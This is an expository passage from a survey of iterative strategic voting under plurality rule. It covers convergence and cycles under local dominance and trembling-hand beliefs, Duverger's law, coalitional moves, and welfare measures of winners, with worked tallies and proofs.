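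Desertion can also stop partway. If all fifteen rank A second, the first five move to A and the tally becomes 50–40–10. B now needs eleven more votes to win, but the voters allow for only ten, so C's remaining ten supporters regard A's victory as certain and see no point in moving. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein show that, after strategic moves have taken place, a hopeless candidate can still have supporters only if the leader's advantage has reached the limit of the voters' doubt and these supporters prefer the leader to every other candidate in contention.

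### Voters with different degrees of doubt

When voters trust a tally to different degrees, as they usually do, one voter's move can prompt another's. Suppose that two of C's supporters rank B second, a confident one with *r* = 2 and a doubtful one with *r* = 33. At 45–40–15 both stay with C, the confident voter because A seems certain to win and the doubtful voter because C still could. Then three other supporters of C move to B, making the tally 45–43–12. Both voters now have a reason to leave C, because the confident voter sees that B could win and the doubtful voter would need *r* = 34 to believe that C still could.

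Meir proved in 2015 that such chains always end, whatever the starting votes, sincere or not, and even if voters differ in how uncertain they are. A voter may switch to any vote that dominates the current one, not only the favourite among them, provided the new vote is not itself dominated. Voters may move together in groups of any size above some minimum; without that minimum, ever smaller groups could keep moving forever. The theorem also assumes an electorate so large that a single voter has negligible weight. A longer version of the paper with the same title, *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (Meir 2014), extends the result to ordinary finite electorates, but only if voters move one at a time.

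The proof starts by supposing that a cycle exists. L is the candidate who falls to the lowest score among those whose votes change during the cycle. The next voter to join L after that low point must regard L as a possible winner. Every other candidate in the cycle has at least as many votes, so the voter must regard them as possible winners too, including D, the candidate the voter is leaving. Exact ties aside, a cautious voter leaves a possible winner only if it is the one the voter likes least. D is therefore the voter's least favourite candidate in the cycle.

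To complete the cycle, the voter must go back to D. A cautious voter never moves to the worst possible winner, so when the voter returns there must be a possible winner even worse than D, Z, outside the cycle. Z's score never changes. If it is at least as high as L's lowest score, Z was already a possible winner when the voter left D, so D was not the worst. If it is lower, the candidate the voter left for D was also a possible winner, and a better one than D, so the voter would not have moved. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

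Meir measures doubt in proportion to each candidate's support. With *r* = 0.1, a candidate's true total may be anywhere from the reported total divided by 1.1 to the reported total multiplied by 1.1. This choice draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people expect the number of births in a hospital to vary by the same percentage whatever the hospital's size, although large numbers in fact vary proportionally less. If the poll shows A, B and C at 45, 40 and 15 per cent, B becomes a possible winner at an *r* of about 0.06 and C only at about 0.73, so voters again desert C over a wide range of doubt.

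The theorem covers only measures of doubt that treat each candidate's total separately, so it does not cover the measure in the 45–40–15 example, which has a shared budget of *r* changes. Under a shared budget, two candidates may each be able to win without being able to tie with each other for first place. For example, at 10–9–7–6 with *r* = 5, any of the four candidates can win, but a tie for first between the last two takes six changes. Meir left open whether voters who measure doubt this way always converge from any starting point.

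In both models, voters treat each tally as either possible or impossible. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) instead lets voters give more credence to tallies close to the reported one than to distant ones. It proves that such voters converge if they are pessimistic enough, meaning that they judge a move mainly by the worst it could do. Every range of tallies around the reported one includes some in which the move changes nothing, so its worst result within any range is never better than no change. A strict pessimist therefore has no gains to weigh against a possible loss, and behaves just as under local dominance. The proofs rely on Meir's theorem, so they have the same limits, including the open question about the shared budget.

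Surugue and Destercke also argue that voters can cycle if they give all nearby tallies equal weight and change their vote whenever doing so improves the result in more of those tallies than it worsens. Their printed example does not establish this, because at its second step a voter leaves their favourite for their second choice while those two are tied for the lead, which improves the result in none of the tallies the voter considers.

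### Other reasons to move or stay

When voters are certain of the tally, a slight preference for honesty keeps C's supporters voting for C. They vote truthfully unless another vote would get them a better winner, and at 45–40–15 no other vote would. A supporter of C who had already moved to B would even return to C. The preference for honesty also removes absurd equilibria, such as a unanimous vote for a candidate whom everyone ranks last. Local dominance alone does not remove them, because voters who see only one possible winner do not change their vote, however much they dislike it.

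If voting takes a little effort, C's supporters stay at home instead of moving to B. But nearly everyone else stays at home too, as in the earlier results on abstention. Each of A's supporters can see that A will win without their vote, and B's supporters can see that they cannot prevent it.

Meir, Lev and Rosenschein combine these motives with doubt by giving each voter a second threshold, *k*. The voter makes strategic moves according to *r*, but votes honestly again, or abstains, only if their current vote would make no useful difference in any tally within *k* changes. They argue that *k* should be larger than *r* because people tend to stick with decisions they have made. With *r* = 10 and *k* = 12, for example, a voter who has moved from C to B does not return to C as soon as the race becomes slightly less close. If all voters have the same *r* and start by voting truthfully, the process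 ends within 3*nm* moves, or 900 in the example.

Economists more often assume that voters weigh probabilities. In Roger Myerson and Robert Weber's 1993 model, voters estimate how likely each pair of candidates is to tie for first place and how much they would gain by breaking each tie, then vote for the candidate who offers the greatest expected benefit. Voters who expect small random errors in other people's votes make similar calculations. Suppose that a supporter of C considers a tie between A and B a hundred times as likely as one between A and C, and ignores the even rarer tie between B and C. If the voter values A at 0 and C at 100, they do better by voting for B as long as they value B at more than 1. Nearly all of C's supporters who prefer B to A would switch to B, but one who finds A and B almost equally bad would stay with C.

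Meir, Lev and Rosenschein object that people are bad at estimating probabilities, and that Myerson and Weber prove an equilibrium exists without showing how voters could find it. Both are good objections, especially for a committee or an online poll. But local dominance doesn't account for how strongly voters feel. With *r* = 10, a voter who is almost indifferent between A and B deserts C just as readily as one who likes B almost as much as C. The expected-utility account seems more plausible here, even if voters don't actually do the calculation.

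Voters might also try to avoid the regret of having wasted a decisive vote. Meir considers voters who choose the ballot with the smallest worst-case regret over the tallies they consider possible, and shows that under his measures of doubt they always vote for their favourite possible winner. At 45–40–15 with moderate doubt, C's voters again move to B. If everyone has the same *r* and starts truthfully, these voters make the same moves as cautious ones who always pick their favourite among the votes that dominate their own. From other starting points, a cautious voter who is backing their second choice may stay there even when their favourite could win, because changing back carries a risk, whereas a regret-avoiding voter changes back. Regret-avoiding voters with different degrees of doubt may have no stable profile.

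In 2012, Annemieke Reijngoud and Ulle Endriss proposed a much simpler rule that needs neither doubt nor probabilities. Voters support their favourite among the top *k* candidates in the latest poll, for some fixed *k*. With *k* = 2, C's supporters vote for A or B. Meir notes in the survey of the field that voters who start truthfully and follow this rule change their vote at most once. But C's supporters would desert just as readily at 35–33–32, where C has a serious chance, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

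### Expecting a candidate to lose

C's supporters leave because they expect C to lose, which makes C's defeat more certain. This can happen even to a popular candidate. Suppose 60 of the hundred voters rank C first, but everyone expects a race between A and B. Half of C's supporters vote for A and half for B, and once the other 40 votes are added, the tally is 51–49–0. With *r* = 10, nobody sees C as a possible winner, so nobody returns to C. Another round of voting produces the same tally, which seems to confirm what everyone believed.

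Conitzer and Walsh describe this danger in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. They point out that everyone may know that C is widely liked and still desert C, because nobody knows that the others know it too. The harm can also outlast the election, because nobody can tell from the final tally how popular C really was, which makes it harder to identify good candidates next time.

If people begin by voting truthfully, this trap cannot arise, since the first tally would show 60 votes for C. The assumption of a truthful start therefore matters a great deal, and it is least convincing when voters arrive with expectations from earlier elections or the press. Even a truthful start reveals only first choices. In the 45–40–15 election, suppose all of A's and B's supporters rank C second. C would beat A by 55 votes to 45 and B by 60 to 40 in two-way contests, but C's supporters still leave and no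 one switches to C.

Deserters also need to agree on whom to desert. Suppose that the tally is 40–30–30 and that all the supporters of B and C rank A last. Together they could defeat A, but each group would prefer the other to switch. If every voter has the same *r* of 11 or more, each group still considers its own candidate a possible winner. Nobody switches, and A wins although 60 voters rank A last.

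Fey (1997) argues in *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* that such three-way splits are fragile. In Fey's model, voters learn about the candidates' chances from a series of polls. An equilibrium in which all three candidates receive votes exists, but it requires extreme coordination. Any variation in beliefs leads voters away from it, towards an equilibrium with only two serious candidates. The polls help voters settle on the same two by showing which candidates are viable.

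Under the cutoff rule, this can happen in the example when voters differ in their doubt. A supporter of B with *r* = 10 thinks that C could win but B could not, because B's tally of 30 already includes this voter's ballot. The voter moves to C, making the tally 40–29–31. B's remaining supporters now leave if their *r* is between 9 and 11. After another departure the range is 8 to 12, and it keeps widening as long as a supporter of B within it moves. C's supporters no longer have any reason to move to B. But a supporter of C with *r* = 10 could equally have moved first, and then C would have collapsed instead.

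Cautious voters do not always switch so readily. If everyone in this election has *r* = 20, even a 40–25–35 split is stable, because B's supporters still think that B might win. Whether a three-way split survives repeated polls therefore depends on how voters treat a small chance of success. Voters who weigh probabilities abandon the weaker challenger once the odds shift enough, while those who follow local dominance stay until they think that candidate cannot win.

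### Duverger's law

*Duverger's law*, named after the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, is the tendency of plurality voting to concentrate support on two candidates. The term often refers more broadly to the claim that plurality elections create and preserve two-party systems. Local dominance explains part of this concentration of support by showing how voters who see the same tally come to abandon a third candidate without agreeing to do so. Simulations by Meir, Lev and Rosenschein produce the same concentration.

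In real elections, however, trailing candidates usually keep some of their support. Myatt (2007) argues in *On the theory of strategic voting* that the total desertion found in earlier theories, including that of Myerson and Weber, does not fit election results. In Myatt's model, voters have no reliable public tally, so they judge the candidates' support from private evidence, such as conversations and their own imperfect reading of polls. Only some of them desert in the single stable equilibrium. Strategic voting also limits further desertion in the model, because the more other people vote strategically, the less reason any one voter has to do so. Applied to the British general election of 1997, the model suggests that the Conservative Party may have lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting.

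Under local dominance, a third candidate can also keep some votes, for other reasons. Ten voters stayed with C at 50–40–10 because they thought A was safe, and voters with very little or very great doubt may never leave. But when voters share a tally, some desertions can cause others, as when three departures from C prompted two more. Together, these models suggest that Duverger's law should hold most strongly where everyone can see the same reliable count, as in a committee or an online poll. *Strategic voting under conditions of uncertainty* examines the role of information with a computer model of individual voters, in which more than two parties can emerge under plurality voting.

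All these accounts of desertion take the list of candidates as given. A country may have two main parties because other parties chose not to compete, rather than because voters deserted them. *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting* uses a model with sincere voters and candidates who care about policy to show that the candidates' choices are enough to produce a two-way contest. Two large parties are therefore weak evidence that voters desert their favourites. Desertion within each district also does not guarantee two parties nationally, since voters in different districts may settle on different pairs.

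## When many voters revise at once

When voters take turns, each one sees the effect of the last change before making the next. If they rely on published polls instead, many may respond to the same figures by changing their vote before the next poll appears. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, calls this synchronous voting, even though people may revise at different moments between polls. Kloeckner considers it the better model of large political elections, which have far fewer polls than voters.

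Weigel and colleagues give a four-voter example of what can go wrong. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates A, B, C, voter 3 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 4 ranks them C, B, A. A lottery settles ties. Everyone first votes truthfully, so A wins with two votes to one each for B and C. Voter 3 ranks A last and cannot make B win, but can force a tie between A and C by switching to C. Voter 4 can likewise force a tie between A and B by switching to B.

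If the two voters took turns, the first to move would create a tie that no voter could improve on alone, and the process would end. If both respond to the same poll, they swap candidates. The votes become (A, A, C, B), the tally stays at 2–1–1 and A still wins. Each then has the same reason as before to join the other, so they swap back, and the cycle repeats forever. Because the tally never changes, anyone who saw only the polls would think the voting had settled.

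Voters 3 and 4 do not coordinate. Meir and colleagues point out that voters who move at the same time each act as if nobody else were moving, so their joint move can leave them all worse off. In this election (A, A, B, B) and (A, A, C, C) are both stable, and the two voters move toward different ones. Meir cites a general result that if a finite game has more than one equilibrium, players respond only to the current position, and any group may move at once, then some sequence of moves cycles.

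### Imagining that other votes may change

In most elections no single vote can change the winner, so a theory of how people respond to polls has to explain why they would change their votes at all. Weigel and colleagues use *trembling-hand beliefs*, an idea from game theory that Svetlana Obraztsova and colleagues applied to plurality voting in 2016. Each voter sets their own ballot aside and imagines that every other ballot might change by accident, though none actually does. With *m* candidates, each of those votes stays where it is with probability 1 − *p* and moves to each of the other candidates with probability *p*/(*m* − 1). The voter then chooses the ballot with the highest expected value when *p* is extremely small.

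The probability of a situation that requires *k* changes is roughly proportional to *p*ᵏ. When *p* is tiny, situations that need few changes are much more likely than those that need many, so a voter can concentrate on the fewest changes that would make their vote matter.

In the 45–40–15 election, a supporter of C who ranks B second sees the other votes standing at 45–40–14. If two people moved from A to B, the tally would be 43–42–14 and one more vote for B would produce a tie. A vote for C could make a difference only if at least 19 people changed their votes, because C has to catch up with both A and B. The voter therefore moves to B. How strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another would matter only if the situations being compared required the same number of changes.

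Weigel and colleagues prove that a voter who is never indifferent between two candidates always has exactly one best ballot under these beliefs. Each set of votes therefore leads to exactly one set of votes in the next round. Since there are finitely many ways to vote, the process must either reach a stable profile or enter a cycle.

### When one revision is enough

Suppose everyone votes truthfully in the first poll and the two leaders are each at least four votes ahead of every other candidate. Weigel and colleagues prove that after a single revision every voter supports whichever of the two leaders they prefer, and that this profile is stable. The outcome matches that of a sincere runoff between the leaders, although nobody formally eliminates the other candidates. The theorem holds for any number of candidates. It also holds if voters think changes towards some candidates are more likely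 than towards others, provided that no direction becomes negligibly likely compared with the rest as *p* shrinks.

Voters with trembling-hand beliefs never consider a result certain, so at 45–40–15 all fifteen of C's supporters leave at once, even if they all rank A second. Under local dominance with *r* = 10, ten of them stayed with C when all fifteen ranked A second.

The proof starts with one voter's choice. Setting aside the voter's own ballot reduces a candidate's lead by at most one vote, so the voter sees both leaders, A and B, at least three votes ahead of everyone else. Let *d* be the gap between A and B. Each changed ballot can narrow this gap by at most two votes, and *d*/2 changes, rounded up, are enough for one vote to decide between them.

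The same number of changes cannot bring a third candidate within one vote of A. A starts at least *d* + 3 votes ahead of any such candidate, and *d*/2 changes, rounded up, reduce this lead by at most *d* + 1, so A stays at least two votes ahead. One more vote for the third candidate therefore could not produce a tie. In these situations, a vote for the preferred leader is never worse than any other vote, and in some it is better. Situations that need more changes are too unlikely to outweigh this advantage.

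Because everyone starts by voting truthfully, the two leaders' supporters already vote for the leader they prefer, so they stay. Both leaders therefore keep at least four votes while every other candidate drops to zero. By the same reasoning, nobody then wants to move again.

A four-vote lead over the third candidate is hard for the runner-up to get in a small group. In a committee of nine with four candidates, it is possible only if nobody supports a third candidate. With three candidates and changes equally likely in every direction, the runner-up needs a lead of only two votes, or one if the gap between the two leaders is even.

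The even number matters because it affects what a single changed vote can do. At 5–3–2, the leaders are two votes apart. A supporter of B who ranks C last sees the other votes at 5–2–2. If one of A's voters moved to B, the others would stand at 4–3–2, and this voter could create a tie by voting for B. If one of A's voters moved to C instead, the others would stand at 4–2–3, and A would win whether this voter chose A or B. Voting for B carries no comparable risk, so the voter stays with B.

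At 4–3–2, where the gap is one, the same voter sees 4–2–2. If one of A's voters then moved to C, the tally would be 3–2–3. A vote for A would elect A, but a vote for B would produce a three-way tie and give C a one-in-three chance of winning.

Weigel and colleagues use this tally to show how the process can settle late. A's four supporters value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. B's three supporters value B at 1, A at 0.95 and C at 0, and C's two supporters value C at 1, B at 0.95 and A at 0. By voting for B, B's supporters could gain 0.05 if someone moved from A to B, but could lose 0.3 if someone moved from A to C, which is equally likely. A move from C to B would also favour a vote for B, but not by enough to outweigh the possible loss. All three therefore move to A.

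At the same time, C's two supporters move to B, because either of them can create a tie with A that way. The next tally is 7–2–0, with both of B's votes coming from C's supporters. With C out of contention, B's original supporters no longer risk anything by voting for B, so they return. The tally becomes 4–5–0, which is stable. B, whom five of the nine voters prefer to A, wins even though all of B's original supporters left after the first poll.

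Failures of this kind occur only when the truthful poll has a near-tie for second place, and near-ties become rare as the electorate grows. Suppose that each of *N* voters draws their preferences independently from the same distribution, and that every candidate has some chance of being a voter's favourite. The gap between two equally popular candidates behaves like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Its typical size grows with √*N*, so the chance that it is three votes or fewer shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Weigel and colleagues conclude that the chance of not settling in one revision is at most of this order, so quadrupling the number of voters halves this upper bound. If two candidates are each more popular than all the rest, the chance falls exponentially as *N* grows.

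This is a plausible account of why Duverger's law so often holds after a single informative poll. It depends on the poll being truthful. It also assumes that voters are independent, which leaves out anything that brings the second and third candidates closer in votes, such as a campaign in which each tries to win over the other's supporters.

### Polls that keep moving

The swap between voters 3 and 4 left the tally unchanged. In another of Weigel and colleagues' examples, with six voters, the tally changes after every poll.

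| Voters | Ranking | First poll | Second poll | Third poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, C, B | A | C | C |
| 3 and 4 | B, C, A | B | C | C |
| 5 | C, A, B | C | A | C |
| 6 | C, B, A | C | B | C |
| Tally (A–B–C) | | 2–2–2 | 1–1–4 | 0–0–6 |

The fourth poll is the same as the first, which completes the cycle. The cycle occurs only if voters like their second choice enough. On a scale from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the first, voters 1 to 4 must value C at more than 9/11, and voters 5 and 6 must value their second choice at more than 1/2.

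At 2–2–2, any voter who switches alone can turn the three-way lottery into a certain win for their second choice, so all six switch. C now leads with four votes, none of them from C's own supporters. After the second poll, voters 5 and 6 return to C. Voters 1 and 2 stay with C because B, their last choice, might win if they moved. From 1–1–4, if one of them went back to A and one other person moved from C to B, the result would be a three-way tie. Voters 3 and 4 stay for the same reason, with A and B swapped.

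Once everyone votes for C, that danger seems remote. Voter 1 sees the other votes at 0–0–5. If two people moved from C to A, voter 1 could create a tie by also voting for A. If two people moved from C to B, C would win regardless. Voting for A therefore looks safe. Voters 1 to 4 all reason this way at the same time, go back to their favourites and recreate the tie they wanted to avoid.

This cycle does little harm. Four of the six voters prefer C to A and four prefer C to B, and C is the sole leader in two polls out of three.

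Weigel and colleagues prove that with three candidates, a cycle that repeats every three polls must involve at least four voters who change their vote. One voter alone cannot produce such a cycle, because the others' votes would never change and that voter would always respond to them in the same way.

Two changing voters cannot produce such a cycle either. Voters with trembling-hand beliefs never vote for their last choice, so each of the two would switch between two candidates and keep the same vote after exactly one of the three polls. But when one of them keeps the same vote, the other faces the same situation as before and keeps theirs after the next poll. The first voter then also faces the same situation and keeps their vote a second time, which contradicts the requirement that they do so only once. A longer argument rules out three voters. A computer search found no such cycle with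 four or five changing voters and up to ten fixed votes for each candidate, so six may be the minimum.

In a more worrying cycle, the lead passes between candidates. Six voters attach these values to A, B and C.

| Voter | A | B | C | First poll | Second poll | Third poll | Fourth poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | B | B | B | B |
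| 4 | 5/6 | 1 | 0 | B | A | B | A |
| 5 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | C | B | C | B |
| 6 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | C | C | A | C |
| Tally (A–B–C) | | | | 2–2–2 | 1–4–1 | 3–2–1 | 3–2–1 |

After the fourth poll the votes return to those of the first, so the winner depends only on the number of polls held. B would win if voting stopped at the second poll, and A would win if it stopped at the third or fourth. Three of the six voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, so majority preference does not settle which result is better.

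The third and fourth polls have the same tally, yet voter 4 responds to them in opposite ways. At the third poll, voter 4 is voting for B and sees the other votes at 3–1–1. A wins whether voter 4 votes for A or B, so voter 4 decides by imagining changes in the other votes, which on balance favour voting for A. At the fourth poll, voter 4 is voting for A and sees the other votes at 2–2–1. A vote for B would elect B, so voter 4 switches back to B.

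Cycles can also become longer as the electorate grows. For any odd number *ℓ* ≥ 3, Weigel and colleagues construct an election with three candidates and 3(*ℓ* + 4) voters in which the tally repeats every *ℓ* polls and the complete set of votes repeats every 2*ℓ* polls. For *ℓ* = 5 there are 27 voters. Nine rank the candidates A > C > B, nine B > C > A and nine C > A > B. The truthful tally is 9–9–9. The next two tallies are 0–0–27 and 8–8–11, and then the tally cycles through 2–2–23, 5–5–17, 4–4–19, 3–3–21 and 6–6–15 before returning to 2–2–23.

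The construction pairs each voter who ranks the candidates A, C, B with one who ranks them B, C, A. The two either vote for their own favourites or both vote for C, their shared second choice. When an odd number of pairs are voting for their favourites, every pair switches to the other option after the next poll. When the number is even, the response depends on how much the voters value C, and these values can be chosen so that the tally goes through a long sequence. When the tally first repeats, two pairs have exchanged roles, so the individual votes take twice as long to repeat. Small differences in how much voters value C do not break the cycle.

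C is the sole leader throughout the cycle, so the endless vote switching never affects the result. Of the 27 voters, 18 prefer C to either rival. Weigel and colleagues leave open whether a long cycle can change the leader.

### Large electorates and voters who do not react

The four-voter swap happens because one ballot is a large share of four. Voter 3 leaves out their own vote for B and sees 2–0–1, while voter 4 leaves out their own vote for C and sees 2–1–0, so each thinks the other's candidate is stronger. If 50 per cent of a large electorate voted for A, 25 per cent for B and 25 per cent for C, leaving out one ballot would make no visible difference. Voters who follow local dominance would then consider either both B and C possible winners or neither, and would have no reason to switch from one to the other.

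The general result about games with several equilibria applies only when the number of players is finite. Meir's convergence theorem for cautious voters treats each voter's own weight as negligible, so it can hold even when groups of voters respond to the same poll. The proof still holds if voters' certainty about the figures changes between polls.

In *Iterative Calculus of Voting Under Plurality*, Vasselai (2022) studies voters who all revise at once, knowing only each candidate's latest share of the vote. They use these shares to estimate the chance that one more vote for each candidate would make or break a tie for first place, and weigh these chances by how much they would gain. Vasselai proves that the probability of reaching a stable profile approaches one as the electorate grows.

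If two candidates are clearly ahead, a tie involving anyone else becomes negligibly likely compared with a tie between those two. Every voter then moves to whichever of the two they prefer, and the process ends after one round. If several candidates share the lead, voters first desert the candidates behind them, and the field keeps shrinking until two remain or the votes stop changing. Exact ties are rare in a large electorate, so the first case is the usual one.

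Vasselai thus reaches conclusions similar to those of Weigel and colleagues, but lets the electorate grow, whereas they keep it fixed and let the chance of a changed vote shrink. Vasselai's voters all draw the same estimate of the chances from the tally, so two voters with the same preferences always respond alike. The long cycles that Weigel and colleagues find depend on voters who leave their own ballots out of the count and can therefore respond differently to the same poll.

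In Vasselai's model, small electorates can still cycle in theory, because a vote for a candidate can become more useful when that candidate loses votes as well as when the candidate gains them. Cycles seem rare in practice. Vasselai simulated 10,000 elections with three to six candidates and up to about a hundred voters, who began with random votes. Each election was run with three methods of calculating the chances. The two exact methods always led to a stable profile. The third, an approximation, produced 63 cycles, all with fewer than 55 voters. All the other runs settled within 15 rounds.

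Kloeckner shows that a cycle can persist even if some people ignore the polls. If the cycle does not depend on ties, meaning that slightly different vote shares would lead to the same winners and the same responses, then the same sequence of winners persists when voters' behaviour changes a little. The theorem covers many voting rules. It does not apply to either of the six-voter cycles above, since both pass through an exact three-way tie.

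Kloeckner's worked example uses approval voting, where each person may vote for as many candidates as they like. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, one votes only for A and five vote only for C. If the first six approve both A and B, A gets 7 votes, B gets 6 and C gets 5. A and B now appear to be competing with each other, so each group of three stops approving the other's favourite. The tally falls to 4–3–5 and C wins, although seven of the twelve voters like C least. The first six then approve both A and B again to stop C, and the tally returns to 7–6–5.

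The cycle continues even if only 85 per cent of each group of voters react to a poll and the other 15 per cent keep their previous ballots. Voters need to behave this way only after polls in which all the candidates are at least four percentage points apart, and their response to closer polls makes no difference. A modest amount of inertia therefore does not stop the cycle, and Kloeckner does not establish how much would. In simulations of approval voting with six candidates, at most 1.3 per cent of cases under the simplest voting behaviour produced a cycle or a stable result that failed to elect an existing Condorcet winner (a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival). The figure reached 15 per cent when voters refused to approve anyone below a personal threshold.

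Taking turns prevents cycles more reliably when voters know the exact tally, because best replies from truthful votes then converge. For voters with trembling-hand beliefs, Weigel and colleagues leave open whether cycles can occur even when people move one at a time. Outside plurality voting, Goldberg and colleagues study two voters who submit full rankings and repeatedly revise them, each putting their true favourite first and the current winner last. If there are three candidates and the voters take turns, no cycle is longer than two steps under any rule that never elects a candidate whom both voters rank below the same other candidate. If both revise at once, cycles under a slightly narrower class of rules can have as many steps as there are candidates.

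### Groups that coordinate

Voters who can talk to each other could avoid the accidental swap by agreeing on a candidate. Goldberg and colleagues study plurality voting in which the members of any group may change their votes together if every member votes for the new winner and prefers it to the old one. A profile is stable, or a strong Nash equilibrium, only if no group has such a move. This is much stricter than requiring that no single voter has one.

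Leaving aside even splits, only a Condorcet winner can win in such a profile, because a majority that preferred another candidate could all vote for that candidate and elect them. But coordination does not always lead voters to the Condorcet winner. Goldberg and colleagues give a five-voter election in which coordination makes a stable result impossible to reach.

Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates A, B, C. Voter 3 ranks them B, A, C, voter 4 ranks them C, A, B, and voter 5 ranks them C, B, A. Ties are broken in the order C, B, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three votes to two. When everyone votes truthfully, the tally for A, B and C is 2–1–2, and C wins on the tie-break. If only one voter could move at a time, voter 3 would switch from B to A, A would win by 3–0–2, and the process would end there.

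Groups can undo this result, and one possible sequence brings them back to the start.

| Move | Tally (A–B–C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful start | 2–1–2 | C |
| Voter 3 moves to A | 3–0–2 | A |
| Voters 3 and 5 move to B | 2–2–1 | B |
| Voter 4 moves to A | 3–2–0 | A |
| Voters 4 and 5 move to C | 2–1–2 | C |

A profile is stable in this election only if voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 all vote for A. If voter 1, 2 or 3 did not, voters 4 and 5 could elect C together, and if voter 4 did not, voters 3 and 5 could elect B. It is difficult to get voters 3 and 4 to settle on A, because voter 3 prefers A only to C and so joins A only when C is winning, while voter 4 prefers A only to B and so joins A only when B is winning.

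The other three voters rank C last, so C needs the votes of both voter 4 and voter 5 to win. Voter 4 is therefore still voting for C when voter 3 joins A for the last time, and must join A later, after B has taken the lead without voter 3's help. B cannot take the lead from C this way, because voters 4 and 5 would stay with C. B would then need three votes and could get only those of voters 1 and 2.

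B also cannot take the lead from A. Voter 5 is the only voter who could still move to B, so B would already need a vote from voter 1 or voter 2. A would then have at most two votes. Voter 5's previous vote, whether for B or for C, would already have given that candidate two votes and a win over A on the tie-break, so A could not have been in the lead.

Therefore, no sequence of group moves from the truthful start reaches a stable profile, and the voters can keep forming new groups forever. The ability to coordinate prevents the vote from settling here, since short-sighted voters acting alone elect the Condorcet winner in one move.

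Even when groups of voters can reach a stable profile, finding out how quickly may be hard. Goldberg and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether groups can get from the truthful start to a stable profile within a given number of moves, even if all votes count equally. The difficulty lies in finding a short path, since it is easy to check whether a profile is stable. For each rival of the current winner, one assumes that everyone who prefers the rival to the winner votes for the rival, then checks whether the rival wins.

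In the elections that Goldberg and colleagues construct for the proof, *n* voters must join the Condorcet winner, but each can do so only when one of three particular candidates is winning. Electing one of these candidates and then returning the lead to the Condorcet winner takes two moves and brings over at most three of the *n* voters. The limit of 2*n*/3 moves allows only *n*/3 of these two-move detours, so each must bring over three voters whom no other detour covers. Choosing the detours amounts to covering a set exactly with groups of three, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

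Their second hardness result is that it is NP-complete to decide whether group moves can cycle back to a given starting profile after a given number of steps. This result is for a setting where votes may have different weights and each candidate may also have a fixed number of votes that never change. The starting profile need not be truthful.

The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. Let the numbers add up to 2*T*, and let each be the weight of a voter who ranks the candidates B, C, A. One more voter, with weight 1, ranks them C, A, B. A has *T* fixed votes and B has one. Ties go to the candidate first in the alphabet. All the active voters begin by voting for C, so the tally is *T* for A, 1 for B and 2*T* + 1 for C.

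If some of the weighted voters have a combined weight of exactly *T*, they can move to B, which ties B with C at *T* + 1 and elects B. The extra voter then moves from C to A, which ties A with B and elects A. Everyone prefers C to A, so all who moved can return to C, completing a three-step cycle. If the group that moves to B weighs more than *T*, the extra voter cannot elect A, and the process stops. If the group weighs less, B does not win, so the group has no reason to move. A cycle therefore exists only if the numbers can be divided equally.

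That division problem is hard only when the numbers can be very large. The proof therefore does not show how hard it is to detect such cycles when all votes have equal weight.

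## What counts as a good winner

Suppose that 100 voters choose among three candidates.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 17 | C | B | A |
| 8 | C | A | B |

The truthful tally is 40–35–25 and A wins. With exact tallies, nobody can change this alone, because A leads by five votes and a voter who wants to replace A can add only one vote to a rival. But if C's 25 supporters all move to whichever of A and B they prefer, the tally becomes 48–52–0 and B wins. Voters with trembling-hand beliefs do this in a single revision, by the theorem of Weigel and colleagues. Voters who follow local dominance and allow for fourteen changes in the tally reach the same result by moving one at a time, in any order.

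Whether B is a better winner than A depends on how one measures quality.

### Three yardsticks

| Candidate | First choices | Borda total | Two-way contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 88 | loses to B 48–52, loses to C 40–60 |
| B | 35 | 87 | beats A 52–48, loses to C 35–65 |
| C | 25 | 125 | beats A 60–40, beats B 65–35 |

The simplest measure is the number of voters who rank the winner first. By this measure, moving from A to B loses five first choices. The truthful winner always has the most first choices, so a different final winner can at best match it. Kavner and Xia object that this measure reflects how the voting process works more than how well the voters fare. It also leaves out the opinions of voters who did not rank the winner first. A scores 40 although 52 of the other 60 voters rank it last, and it would score the same if all 60 ranked it second.

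*Rank-based utility* adds up the benefit each voter gets from a candidate, based on where the voter ranks that candidate. Each rank has a fixed benefit that is the same for all voters, and a lower rank never gives more than a higher one. On the Borda scale for three candidates, the ranks are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. A gets 80 points from first choices and 8 from second choices, for a total of 88. B gets 70 and 17, for a total of 87, so replacing A with B loses one point out of 88.

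That verdict depends on the scale. Suppose a first choice is worth 1, a last choice 0 and a second choice *v*. A's total is then 40 + 8*v*, B's is 35 + 17*v* and C's is 25 + 75*v*. B beats A if *v* is above 5/9, so A is narrowly ahead on the Borda scale, which sets *v* at one half. C is the best of the three whenever *v* is above about 0.22. C therefore stays first over a wide range of scales, while a small change from the Borda scale can reverse the order of A and B.

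A third measure is the *two-way majority*, which compares how many voters prefer each of two candidates to the other. By this measure B is better than A, by 52 votes to 48. Wilson (2013), in *Welfare implications of strategic voting*, calls the difference between these two shares of the electorate "net satisfaction", which is 4 per cent here.

The Borda count and the majority disagree here because of C. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of the votes they would receive in two-way contests against each of the other candidates. A would get 48 votes against B and 40 against C, for a total of 88, while B would get 52 against A and 35 against C, for a total of 87. B beats A by four votes in their own contest but gets five fewer than A against C. Someone who cares only about the choice between A and B has no reason to count those five votes, since C does not win either way, but they matter to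 someone who treats them as a sign of how far down the ranking B's opponents place B.

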